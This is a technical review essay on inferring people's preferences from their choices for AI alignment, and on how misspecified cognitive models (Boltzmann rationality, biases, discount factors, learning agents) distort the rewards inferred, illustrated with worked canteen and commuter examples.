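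Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 gamble problems, used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each gamble, and trained a network to reproduce these predictions. Then they trained the network further on real choices, changing its weights only slightly at each step so that it wouldn't lose what it had learned from BEAST.

The first test used data from a 2015 competition in predicting human choices, with 60 problems for training and 30 for testing. Models had to predict the proportion of people who chose each gamble. The table gives the mean squared error and its square root, which is roughly the size of a typical mistake.

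| Method | Mean squared error | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard machine-learning method, given only the gambles | 0.0552 | 23 percentage points |
| BEAST | 0.0099 | 10 points |
| Best earlier combination of BEAST and machine learning | 0.0070 | 8 points |
| Network trained on BEAST, then on people | 0.0053 | 7 points |

Sixty problems are far too few to train a flexible network from scratch, so the theory was very useful. On a larger set of 210 problems from the 2018 competition, the same method had an error of 0.0048, 31% below the 0.0070 of an updated BEAST. The winning entry, which the same team had submitted, had an error of 0.0057. The paper reports a 16% improvement over BEAST, but that figure matches the improvement over the winning entry.

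Bourgin and colleagues then collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems. When they trained on about 100 of these problems, the network that had started from BEAST had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for one that had started from random weights. With the full training set of over 10,000 problems, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947, so starting from a theory made almost no difference.

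In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the starting point still mattered after 8,000 demonstrations. Bourgin and colleagues' network only had to predict choices, which it can eventually learn to do from enough data. But Shah and colleagues' near-optimal start also determined how the system divided its explanation between rewards and planning, which the demonstrations couldn't reveal. More data may therefore make a cognitive model unnecessary as a guard against statistical overfitting, but more data of the same kind won't replace it as a guard against misattribution.

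### What large datasets add

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used 9,831 choice problems from the new data in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They built classic theories into neural networks and let the data fill in the rest. In expected utility theory, for example, the value of a gamble is

V = Σᵢ u(xᵢ) × pᵢ

where xᵢ is a possible payoff, pᵢ is its probability, and u is how much the payoff is worth to the person. Economists usually propose a formula for u. Peterson and colleagues had a network learn it. Prospect theory also lets people distort probabilities, so for that theory they replaced pᵢ with a second learned function, π(pᵢ). At the other extreme, an unconstrained network could use any information about either gamble.

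They trained these models on about 9,000 problems and tested them on about 1,000 others. Expected utility with a learned utility function predicted the majority's choice in 81.4% of problems, prospect theory in 82.3%, and the unconstrained network in 84.8%. Theories written by people did better than learned ones when there was little data, but the learned ones did better as the data grew. None of 21 other well-known theories did better than prospect theory.

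Much of the unconstrained network's advantage came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. Peterson and colleagues built this dependence into a "mixture of theories" with two utility functions and two probability-weighting functions. How much the model uses each function depends on both gambles. It predicted the majority's choice in 84.2% of problems and needed less data than the unconstrained network. When they adjusted it to individual participants, its mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for a standard form of prospect theory.

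The weights here, like ω in Abels and colleagues' formula, describe how people decide rather than how unsure the observer is, even though the approach resembles a set of competing cognitive models.

The mixture also leaves the person's preferences unclear. One of its utility functions treats gains and losses symmetrically, and the other gives losses more weight. Suppose someone turns down a favourable bet because it might lose money. Her choice could mean that losses hurt her more than gains please her, in which case an assistant managing her savings should be cautious. It could also mean that she overestimates how much a loss would hurt, in which case caution will cost her money she would rather have had. Peterson and colleagues call their theory descriptive and say that turning it into a normative one would take further human ingenuity.

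Large datasets can also have faults that held-out tests don't reveal. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) looked at problems in choices13k where one gamble dominates the other, meaning that, for any amount, it is at least as likely to pay that much or more. People should nearly always choose the dominant gamble, but the choices in this dataset were consistently skewed towards 50–50. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the participants were making noisier decisions.

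Suppose a fifth of participants click at random on such problems and everyone else picks the better gamble. Then 10% of choices will be for the worse gamble. A network will learn to predict 10%, and the prediction will also be accurate on held-out problems, because the same pool of participants answered them. Someone who treated the network as a model of preferences would conclude that people prefer less money in one choice out of ten. The mixture of theories has a separate component for dominated gambles, a fixed probability that it learns from the data, so that component may partly describe how people answer online surveys.

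In *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022) studied choices other than gambles. They trained a network on a task in which people repeatedly choose among four options. The network predicted people's choices better than two explicit models, one in which people seek the most rewarding option and one that ignores rewards. Because the network's workings were opaque, the researchers then used the explicit models to help characterise what it had learned.

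*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), which introduced Centaur, argues for a single model of how people choose, learn, plan and explore, since prospect theory explains only their choices. Requiring one cognitive model to fit many tasks could exclude some odd explanations, much like Shah and colleagues' assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks, but it wouldn't exclude a perfect minimiser. The tests in this line of work measure how well models predict what people do, and none shows that the inferred preferences are right.

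### Restricting the form of the model

A developer who trains an accurate network first may not be able to extract an understandable model from it later. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths argue in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (2024) that this extraction can be intractable, meaning that no efficient method is likely to exist.

They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to buy a car based on yes-or-no features, such as whether it is electric or white. In a simple model, only some features matter to her, and she buys if the car has enough of them. Finding a rule of exactly this form that fits her choices is intractable in general. But if the features can have any numerical weights, efficient methods can find a rule that predicts her choices accurately. This rule may put a small weight on every feature, so it may not show which ones matter to her. The intractability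 result concerns the hardest cases, and a given dataset may be much easier. Still, the result is a reason to choose an understandable form before training.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. They study decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, people had described using shortcuts for such decisions. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Others counted how many features favoured each patient.

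Cousins and colleagues therefore model the decision in two stages. An "editing rule" first turns each feature of a patient into a score. The rule might ignore the feature, apply a threshold, or give less and less credit for each extra unit. A fixed rule then combines the scores. They derive this structure from axioms about the probability of choosing one option over another:

- **Complementarity.** The order of the two options makes no difference.
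- **Weak transitivity.** The probability of choosing A over C can be calculated from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
- **Codomain span.** For any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another option that the person would choose it over with that probability.
- **Noninteractive compositionality.** The effect of changing two features can be calculated from the effects of changing each one alone.

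They prove that these axioms, with weak transitivity given by a continuous function, imply

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σᵢ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)])

Here Aᵢ is the value of feature i for patient A, hᵢ is the editing rule for that feature, and σ is an S-shaped curve. If σ is the logistic curve, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a learned score for each feature. For example, if someone chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each score difference is 1. The difference between A and C is then 2, so she should choose A over C 88% of the time. A weaker version of the fourth axiom lets some features change the editing rules for others.

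Cousins and colleagues stress that their axioms are weaker than those of classical choice theory, and that weak transitivity alone doesn't assume a single underlying utility. But their theorem shows that the first three axioms together imply a single score for each option. The researchers also acknowledge that real people sometimes violate transitivity and complementarity.

They tested the approach on two groups of real people and five simulated decision-makers. The first group had 15 people with about 383 usable answers each, and the second had 40 people with about 330 each. Each simulated decision-maker made 1,000 choices using shortcuts from the interviews. For every person, they trained a separate model on 70% of the choices and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this 20 times. The average accuracies were:

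| Model | First group | Second group | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic model, one weight per feature | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model was about as accurate as the ordinary logistic model. Its advantage was larger for the simulated decision-makers, but Cousins and colleagues had designed them to use the kinds of shortcut that the model can represent. The two-stage model also needed fewer training examples to reach high accuracy, as one would expect from a well-chosen restriction.

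The simulations also test whether the models' explanations are correct. One simulated decision-maker gave patients one point each for gaining more years of life than the other patient, having dependents, and having waited more than six years, with some noise added. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds. The logistic model was nearly as accurate, at 74% against 76%, but it couldn't show the thresholds because it can only represent linear effects.

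There is no such check for real people. One participant in the first group seemed to care mainly about whether a patient had any dependents, and gave little extra credit for a second. The number of years a patient would gain mattered to her only if the patient had no dependents. The model's accuracy for her was 78%, compared with 76% for the logistic model, which is only slight evidence for these details. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies still need to test whether people understand and trust such models.

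Even if the details are right, they don't distinguish her preferences from her shortcuts. She may think that a second child adds little to a patient's claim, or she may have stopped counting children because she had to make sixty of these decisions each day. The editing rule has the same shape in both cases. A system that allocated kidneys on her behalf should copy the rule in the first case and probably not in the second. Cousins and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they ask whether their axioms align a system with the process people use or with an idealised one.

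## What happens when every assumed cognitive model is wrong?

Weighing rival cognitive models works best when one of them describes the person correctly. In practice they will all be wrong to some degree, because nobody has a complete theory of how people make decisions. A nearly right model sometimes still leads the system to infer nearly right preferences, but this depends on the kind of error and on how much information the system already has about what the person could want.

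### A tiny error in the wrong place

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a nearly correct model of a person can lead a system to infer completely wrong preferences. In its example, a person chooses any number between 0 and 1, pictured here as a shower dial that runs from cold to hot. A number θ, also between 0 and 1, represents how hot she likes her showers. The system assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, and she is, except that if she likes cold showers, she is very strongly attracted to settings extremely close to 1.

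She sets the dial to 1, and the system infers that θ is about 1 when it is really about 0, which is the largest error possible. But the quirk affects such a narrow range of settings that her overall behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts, and we can make the difference as small as we like by narrowing the range.

The general theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations. For any allowed error in the model, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour deviates from the model by no more than that error but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward's parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of parameters. This doesn't require unlucky data, because each observed action is the one this person was most likely to take.

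Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice. The quirk has to be at exactly the settings that the system observed, and the person must find nearly identical settings unattractive. Her probability density peaks at 1, but the peak is so narrow that she would seldom choose a setting inside it. The construction also needs a continuous range of actions, so it doesn't work for a choice between separate options, such as soup and salad.

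### When a better model gives better preferences

The second theorem in the same paper is more encouraging. It measures the error in a cognitive model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour. If p(a) is the true probability of action a and q(a) is the model's, then

KL = Σₐ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

The divergence is the average log score, in nats, that the model loses per action compared with a model that knows the true probabilities. It is zero if the model's probabilities are right, and infinite if the person sometimes takes an action to which the model assigns zero probability.

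Hong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average is over the situations the person encounters, with the model given her true reward function. Improving the model therefore lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward.

The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which both the true and the assumed model must satisfy. If the logarithm of any action's probability is plotted against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as c specifies. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

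Planning can break the condition, because the same first step may lead to two different goals. In a counterexample from the paper, a person stands in the middle of a 3×3 grid. Going up is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if θ is between 4 and 6. The plot therefore has two peaks. Seeing her go up suggests that θ is either low or high, and a small error in the model could determine which one the system picks.

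Even when the condition holds, a small divergence can allow a fairly large error in the inferred reward. Suppose soup is worth 1 unit more than salad to the canteen worker and her β is 1, so she buys soup on 73% of days. A developer assumes that her β is two-thirds. Given her true reward function, his model predicts soup on 66% of days, which is a KL divergence of only 0.011 nats. But to match the 73%, the system has to infer that soup is worth 1.5 units more, which is 50% too high and gives a squared error of 0.25. If the developer knows that the dishes' values differ by at most 1.5 units, c is about 0.087 and the theorem allows a squared error of up to 0.26.

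A wider range of possible values would make c smaller and the guarantee weaker. If someone buys soup almost every day, it is hard to tell from her choices whether soup is worth 3 units more to her or 4.

Hong and colleagues also assume that the right model would recover the true reward from the same data, so their theorem doesn't cover errors caused by unlucky sampling or by several rewards explaining the behaviour equally well.

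### Tests with landers and lava

Hong and colleagues tested how reward error depends on model error in three simulated grid worlds. A simulated person could head past lava to a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated this chance and others were short-sighted, but the system assumed that they were noisily optimal. The error in the inferred value of the goal rose less than proportionally with the KL divergence, the measure of model error.

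The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their engines, and others were still learning to play.

The researchers then collected games from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a single policy to imitate all ten and gave the system a series of models, each a mixture of near-optimal play and this human policy. The error in the inferred location shrank as the human policy's share of the mixture grew.

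This is unusually direct evidence, because the experimenters knew where the pad was and could check the answer. But the "person" was an average of ten people, and the system had to infer only one number. The better models also came from mixing in the policy the system was trying to explain. A developer who had that policy for a real person would already have solved much of the problem.

Hong and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the KL divergence for two biases. The bounds are proportional to the person's error about the discount factor or about the consequences of actions, and they are very loose. In a task like their grid worlds, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, the formula allows a divergence of up to about 670 nats for a person whose real discount factor is 0.97. The experiments are much better evidence that such errors can be harmless.

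### Wrong discount factors and wrong consequences

Skalse and Abate reach a less reassuring conclusion about the same two errors. They ask which mistakes a cognitive model can contain while every reward function the system might infer from unlimited data still leads to the right behaviour.

A system that assumes perfect optimality can explain variation in a person's choices only if the actions she chooses are equally good, though she may divide her choices among them in any proportion. If she sometimes takes each available action, the system has to treat them all as equally good, even if some of her choices were mistakes.

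The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error. If we only need the best policy, the person's most probable action in every situation just has to be the one a perfect planner would value most. The noise can otherwise follow almost any pattern. A procrastinator breaks the condition because she is most likely to wait when she ought to work. If we need the system to rank every policy correctly, including the bad ones, the model can only be wrong about β, because a wrong β only scales all the values up or down.

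The maximum-causal-entropy model, which assumes people maximise their reward plus a bonus for varying their actions, falls between these two. It is also robust to a wrong β.

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor, because of shaping, the adjustment to rewards that leaves behaviour unchanged. Suppose a commuter can walk through a park, and the system assumes a discount factor of 0.9. It can't rule out a reward function that subtracts 9 units when she enters the park and adds 10 when she leaves on the next step. At that discount factor, the 10 units are worth 9 when she enters, so the two changes cancel.

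If her real discount factor is 0.8, the payment is worth only 8 when she enters, so an assistant that plans with this reward function and the correct discount factor would calculate a loss of 1. With a charge of 900 and a payment of 1,000, the loss would be 100. The assistant could therefore steer her away from the park however much she likes it, and no amount of watching her walk to work would rule this out.

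A mistake about the consequences of actions causes the same problem. Suppose the system assumes that the park gate is open 60% of the time, but the commuter acts on the correct figure of 50%. A reward function could subtract 5.4 units for trying the gate and add 10 for leaving the park. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected reward for leaving is worth 5.4 units under the system's assumption, which cancels the penalty. At the true figure it is worth only 4.5, so trying the gate appears to bring a net loss of 0.9 units.

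A wrong discount factor did so little damage in the grid worlds because the system had to infer only the value of the goal. It couldn't represent penalties and rewards along the route, so shaping couldn't mislead it. A developer can get the same protection by restricting the rewards the system can infer, provided that the person's actual rewards fit the restriction.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a later paper by Skalse and Abate, measures how wrong the inferred reward can be, not only whether it is good enough. Even an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor or the consequences of actions can cause a large error. The paper's conclusions about other kinds of small error are also pessimistic, partly because its measure ignores the overall size of the rewards. Suppose one worker values soup 0.001 more than salad and another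 values it 0.001 less. At β = 1 they buy soup on 50.025% and 49.975% of days respectively, so a tiny error in the model could make the system confuse them. This mistake is negligible by Hong and colleagues' measure but as bad as an error can be by Skalse and Abate's, because the two workers have opposite preferences.

Which measure is more sensible depends on why the worker chooses almost at random. If she hardly cares what she eats, the mistake does her very little harm. But she may care a great deal and be unable to read the menu. The system can't infer which is true from her lunches, because choices don't reveal β and the size of the rewards separately.

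### A perfect fit from a wrong model

One might hope that a wrong model would give itself away by fitting badly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* explains why it may not. The maximum-entropy model can reproduce any behaviour in which every action has some chance of happening. To see how, set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability:

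R(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

With these rewards, every state has a value of zero once the bonus for varied actions is included. The person therefore has no reason to plan ahead, and the model predicts that she takes each action with probability exp(ln π(a | s)), which equals π(a | s).

The canteen worker buys soup on 73% of days, so her fitted rewards are about −0.31 for soup and −1.31 for salad. These values fit her choices perfectly whether she likes soup, fears nuts or tosses a weighted coin. A normalisation can pick out one reward function, but that function may not be hers if the assumed model of how she decides is wrong.

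Restricting the rewards makes a bad fit possible again. If the developer requires soup to have the same value every day, and the worker buys it only on Mondays, the model will fit poorly. The developer would then know that something is wrong, but not whether it is the cognitive model or the restriction.

### The right kind of bias with the wrong numbers

Some errors in a cognitive model are much more harmful than others. *Human irrationality* compared them using simulated people with several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. In one set of tests, the system received up to 30 steps of behaviour in small random worlds and had to identify the right reward function from 64 candidates.

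The score was the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the true reward function, so lower was better. If all 64 candidates are equally probable at the start, a system that ignores the person scores 4.16. A system that treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational could score worse than one that ignored them.

The paper illustrates this with a short-sighted person who can see only the nearer of two rewards and goes straight to it. A Boltzmann observer wrongly assumes that she considered both, so it concludes that the far reward can't be much better.

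Modelling the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often still let the system infer rewards much better than it did under the Boltzmann assumption. Modelling a slightly wrong kind of bias also helped. Some simulated people considered only a fixed number of future steps, while others discounted future rewards too steeply, and mistaking one for the other was still better than treating their mistakes as random noise. A developer who suspects short-sightedness should therefore probably include some version of it, even without a good estimate of how far ahead the person looks.

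Biased people could be more informative than perfectly rational ones if the system modelled them exactly. If a rational worker always buys soup, her choices show only that she prefers it. The choices of a worker who buys it on 73% of days also show how strongly she prefers it, as long as the system knows her β. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward function they had, so their driving revealed almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching them provided about half of the information needed to identify the reward function.

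But this advantage requires a precise model of the bias. *Human irrationality* reports that a rough model is often enough to get the smaller benefit of avoiding the Boltzmann assumption. All of these results come from simulated people who each had a single bias, and the list of models included the right kind.

The assumed strength of the noise also matters when data are limited, even though Skalse and Abate proved that some error in it is tolerable with unlimited data. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated people with four values of β, from nearly random to nearly optimal. For each person, they tested a system that assumed each of the four values, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With little data, assuming a lower β than the true one worked best. Overall, a slight underestimate seemed better than an overestimate.

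This agrees with the earlier finding that setting β too high particularly harms reward inference. But the test is a weaker check on preferences, because it measured the probability the system gave to the person's best action rather than how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones.

### People who are still learning

Most of these models assume that a person behaves the same way from the first observation to the last. That assumption fails for someone who tries films from different genres before discovering that she likes thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out what a system could infer from such a person's behavior. They proved theorems but ran no experiments.

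The first assumption is only that she learns well enough for the average reward she misses per choice to shrink towards zero. A system can then learn what she likes best just by assuming that her latest choice is her favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total loss will be at most 1 unit more than hers.

However, the system can't learn the rest of her preferences. Suppose she orders soup every day. Soup may be the only dish she likes, or she may like every dish equally, and in either case she is choosing perfectly. No estimate can be close to both possibilities, so the system can't predict how disappointed she will be if the canteen runs out of soup.

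The result is better if her choices are Boltzmann-rational given her current beliefs about what she likes, and those beliefs approach the truth. The system can then use the proportions of her past choices:

estimated value of soup − estimated value of salad = (1/β) × ln(share of soup / share of salad)

Suppose β is 1 and soup is really worth 1 unit more to her, but she spends her first 20 lunches choosing evenly between the two dishes. If she then buys soup on 73% of days, the estimate will be about 0.47 after 40 lunches and about 0.98 after 1,000, because by then the first 20 lunches hardly affect the proportions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove limits on the total error, which imply that the average error shrinks towards zero. The limits are weaker when she rarely chooses one of the options.

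The system must know β, and the canteen worker must eventually learn the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people with limited mental resources may never learn it. If she avoids salad because of the nuts, she may never taste it and discover her mistake.

### When all the models agree

Suppose a developer has five cognitive models, and the system infers under each of them that the worker dislikes salad. This agreement would be strong evidence if the models' errors were independent. If each model then had a 10% chance of misleading the system, all five would mislead it in only one of 100,000 cases.

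But all five models may assume that she knows what is in the salad. If there is a 10% chance that she doesn't, there is about a 10% chance that all five are misleading. A sixth model with the same assumption doesn't lower that chance, even if it describes procrastination or noise in a new way.

Competing models can easily share errors of this sort. A developer could include ten different models of short-sightedness that all use the same map of the world. If the person believes that a road on the map is closed, all ten will give the wrong explanation for her detour. Similarly, several Boltzmann models with different values of β might look varied, but if they all use the same wrong discount factor, shaping can lead to wrong inferences from all of them.

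Agreement among the models is more reassuring when they differ in the assumptions most likely to be wrong. The number of models matters much less. Waiting for every model to agree before acting gives an assistant no protection if the models were bound to agree.

### How averaging stops protecting

Now suppose that the models do disagree. Averaging keeps the system uncertain at first, but this protection fades as data accumulate. If two models start out equally probable, then after n observations the odds between them are roughly

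odds = exp(n × advantage)

where the advantage is how much better the leading model's log score is per observation, on average. In the long run this equals the difference between the two models' KL divergences from the person's real behaviour. The weight goes to the model that predicts her best, even if they are both wrong, and nothing in the formula refers to whether its account of her preferences is true.

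Suppose the canteen worker buys soup on 73% of days because she sometimes worries about nuts. The "soup model" leaves out her worry and predicts soup on 71% of days. The "worry model" correctly represents her preference for salad, but the developer has slightly misjudged how often she worries, so it predicts soup on 66% of days. The soup model therefore fits her choices better, by about 0.01 nats per lunch.

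| Lunches observed | Odds in favour of a model with an advantage of 0.01 nats |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 300 | 20 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 2,000 | 490 million to 1 |

After 100 lunches, the system still gives significant weight to the possibility that she prefers salad, but after 1,000 it gives almost none. A developer's prior odds of a thousand to one in favor of the worry model would only delay this, since 700 lunches would be enough to cancel them.

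The problem is the same as for the person with 99 dull days, but here the system has kept both explanations and weighed them by the rules of probability. If one of the models were exactly right, this calculation would be correct, and the worry model's poor predictions would be strong evidence against it. But when both are approximations, a small advantage in prediction may only mean that the developer estimated one model's details a little better.

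After 1,000 lunches, an assistant that required the models to agree would still ask her what she wanted, because it ignores their weights. If the developer let it disregard any model with a weight below 5%, it would start disregarding the worry model after about 300 lunches.

### Tempering and planning for the worst case

One way to slow the concentration of weight is a tempered posterior. The system raises each model's marginal likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before comparing them:

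P(m | D) ∝ P(m) × P(D | m)^η

With η = 0.1, every ten lunches count as one, so the odds after 1,000 lunches are 2.7 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. But a fixed η only postpones the problem, because the odds will reach 22,000 to 1 after 10,000 lunches.

The developer could instead reduce η as the data grow, so that the evidence never counts for more than, say, 100 lunches. An advantage of 0.01 nats per lunch would then never produce odds above about 2.7 to 1, while an advantage of 0.1 nats could still produce odds of 22,000 to 1. This seems reasonable for approximate models, since it discards those that predict badly and keeps those that are only slightly behind.

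Choosing 100 still requires a judgement about how wrong the models are likely to be. Tempering also slows learning when one of the models is right. And the best predictor stays on top, however small its lead, so a model with excellent predictions but useless rewards, like the one in Shah and colleagues' experiment, would still rank first.

The same idea can apply to inferring rewards within a single model. If the only two possibilities are that soup is worth 1 unit more than salad or 1 unit less, halving β has exactly the same effect on the odds as setting η to one half. This may partly explain why assuming a slightly low β worked well in Bajgar and colleagues' simulations, although their rewards were much more complicated.

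Another approach, robust optimisation, does not use the models' weights. The assistant considers the worst result each action could have under any model on the list, and picks the action whose worst result is best. Suppose the right lunch is worth 1 to the worker and the wrong one −1, and asking her first takes 0.1 off that value. Ordering soup without asking could be worth −1, whereas asking guarantees 0.9. The assistant will therefore ask, even if the odds are 22,000 to 1 that she wants soup.

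Unlike a rule that requires the models to agree, robust optimisation can also act on a compromise. If the assistant can't ask, but a small soup with a side salad is worth 0.5 to her whichever she prefers, it can order that. But one absurd model can control the decision. If the developer includes a perfect minimiser, who always chooses what she wants least, every lunch she has bought counts as a reason to order something else. The method doesn't help him decide which models should be able to rule out an option.

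A less extreme version optimises for a range of bad cases instead of only the worst one. Bajgar and colleagues tested this for uncertainty about rewards in 100 random grid worlds. They compared an assistant that maximised its average reward with a cautious one that maximised its average over the worst 10% of the reward functions still considered possible. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible under the true reward, caution raised the result in those bad cases from 59.9 to 62.1 with the most accurate inference method and from 49.0 to 49.7 with their faster one. Both gains were within the margin of error. Averaged over all the reward functions still considered possible, caution lowered the results from 112.1 to 107.7 and from 106.4 to 89.6, respectively.

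Those simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, and the system knew their β. The cautious assistant was therefore guarding against rewards that a correct model of those people had not ruled out. With a wrong model, the true reward might not be among the possibilities at all, so the worst 10% would not include it either.

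## What evidence can tell competing cognitive models apart?

No amount of data can separate two cognitive models that always predict the same behaviour, so observing more lunches under the same conditions can't show whether the canteen worker dislikes salad or wrongly fears it contains nuts. If the canteen puts up a "no nuts" sign, the predictions differ. The dislike model gives her a 5% chance of buying salad the next day, and the nut model gives her a 70% chance. If she buys it, the odds in favour of the nut model increase by a factor of 14.

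A developer therefore needs situations in which the models make different predictions. This is why five dinners chosen from home were more informative about the doughnut eater than another ninety evenings beside the shop. There are several ways to find or create such situations, but none distinguishes every pair of competing models.

### Tasks with known rewards

Choices alone don't reveal β, but one way to measure it is for an experimenter to tell the person what to value. The developer can then look for the β that makes the person's choices most probable.

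Ghosal and colleagues tested this kind of calibration in grid worlds where a reward function assigns a number to each of four tile colours. They gave simulated people four random reward functions and fitted β to five pieces of feedback on each. They then collected five more pieces of feedback about a reward function hidden from the system, and inferred that function using either the fitted β or a default of 1. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, or decisions about when to stop a robot.

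When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β was off by only about 0.05 on average, and the system did about as well as one that knew the true value. The default did much worse with people who chose very noisily. The paper's proofs help explain why overestimating β is so harmful. If someone picks an option worth 1 unit less than the best one, the model with the true reward function gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β), which is 0.37 at β = 1 but only 0.007 at β = 5. Underestimating β does less damage, because if the person always picks the best option, the true reward function remains one of the best-fitting ones whatever β the system assumes.

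Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, spread over five reward functions. The researchers made the demonstrations deliberately hard by running the game at six steps per second and having the player's piece keep sliding if the player didn't press a key in time. To infer each reward function, they fitted β on the other four. Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the system could choose the type of feedback (p = 0.0001), because the fitted β could indicate that a person's demonstrations were unreliable and the system could request comparisons instead.

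This is direct evidence about inferred rewards because the researchers knew the right answers. But the 35 trials came from only seven people, so they should not be treated as 35 independent observations.

Known rewards can also distinguish whole types of cognitive model. When the rewards are fixed, a model can't account for a person's behaviour by changing what it assumes she wants, so models of short-sightedness and random noise can be compared by how well they predict her moves. Even the model that assumes she perfectly minimises reward fails, provided that she is trying to score points. Shah and colleagues' known-reward algorithm also used fixed rewards to learn an entire planner.

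People may not treat assigned rewards as they treat their own wants. Points for coloured tiles are unlikely to tempt anyone the way a doughnut does, so a calibration game could miss the bias that matters at the shop. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard in some settings to get people to adopt an assigned reward function.

### Does a bias carry over to another task?

Calibration is useful only if a value measured in one task also holds in the next. Ghosal and colleagues tested this across reward functions in their grid worlds, using simulated people with systematic biases. The best-fitting β was similar across reward functions for short-sighted people, but varied much more for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. For the optimistic and pessimistic people, fitting β gave no improvement over the default.

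A stable β didn't guarantee accurate reward inference either. When the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, β hardly varied and the Boltzmann model fitted their behaviour closely, but the system still inferred worse rewards than one given the exact bias. Many different reward functions fitted the behaviour about equally well.

Fitting β could still help a lot when the model was wrong. One simulated person was short-sighted and also paid too much attention to the most intense moments of a route. In this case, fitting β reduced the average loss from 0.37 with the default value to 0.11, where 0 is as good as knowing the true rewards and 1 is no better than moving at random. A system with a perfect model of both biases had an average loss of 0.05.

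The results from the seven real people are a reason not to expect measurements from one task to carry over well to another. These people were nearly perfect at comparisons but much less reliable at demonstrations, in the same grid worlds and with the same rewards, so a β measured on one would have been wrong for the other. None of these tests shows whether someone who is short-sighted in a grid world is also short-sighted about her pension.

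Differences between the two kinds of feedback can be useful evidence. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges where her moves will lead should give misleading demonstrations, but that this error doesn't affect how she compares two finished routes. Suppose someone keeps steering into lava. If she prefers a finished route that avoids lava to one that crosses it, she probably misjudged the controls, but if she prefers the route through lava, she may like lava. This wouldn't help with the canteen worker, because her mistake about what is in the salad would affect her comparisons too.

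### Changed environments

Observing the same person under new conditions can rule out reward functions that fit her behaviour perfectly under the old conditions. The false reward function described earlier subtracted 5.4 units when a commuter tried the park gate and added 10 when she left the park. With the gate open 60% of the time and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty and the expected discounted reward cancelled out.

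Now suppose the council repairs the gate, so that it is open 90% of the time. The expected value of the payment is then 8.1 units, and the false reward function makes trying the gate 2.7 units more attractive than the true one does. At β = 1, the predicted odds that she tries it are about 15 times higher under the false reward function than under the true one. Watching her for a few mornings after the repair should be enough to tell the two reward functions apart, although years of watching her before it would not have been.

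Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, point out that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity about the rewards. They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint that the reward function must satisfy, and measure how many reward functions remain. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because each one implies that the person rejected many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, since they can also rank options that nobody would choose. But they assume that people never make mistakes, so their results don't contradict Ghosal and colleagues, who found that comparisons were already more informative than demonstrations when people were very noisy.

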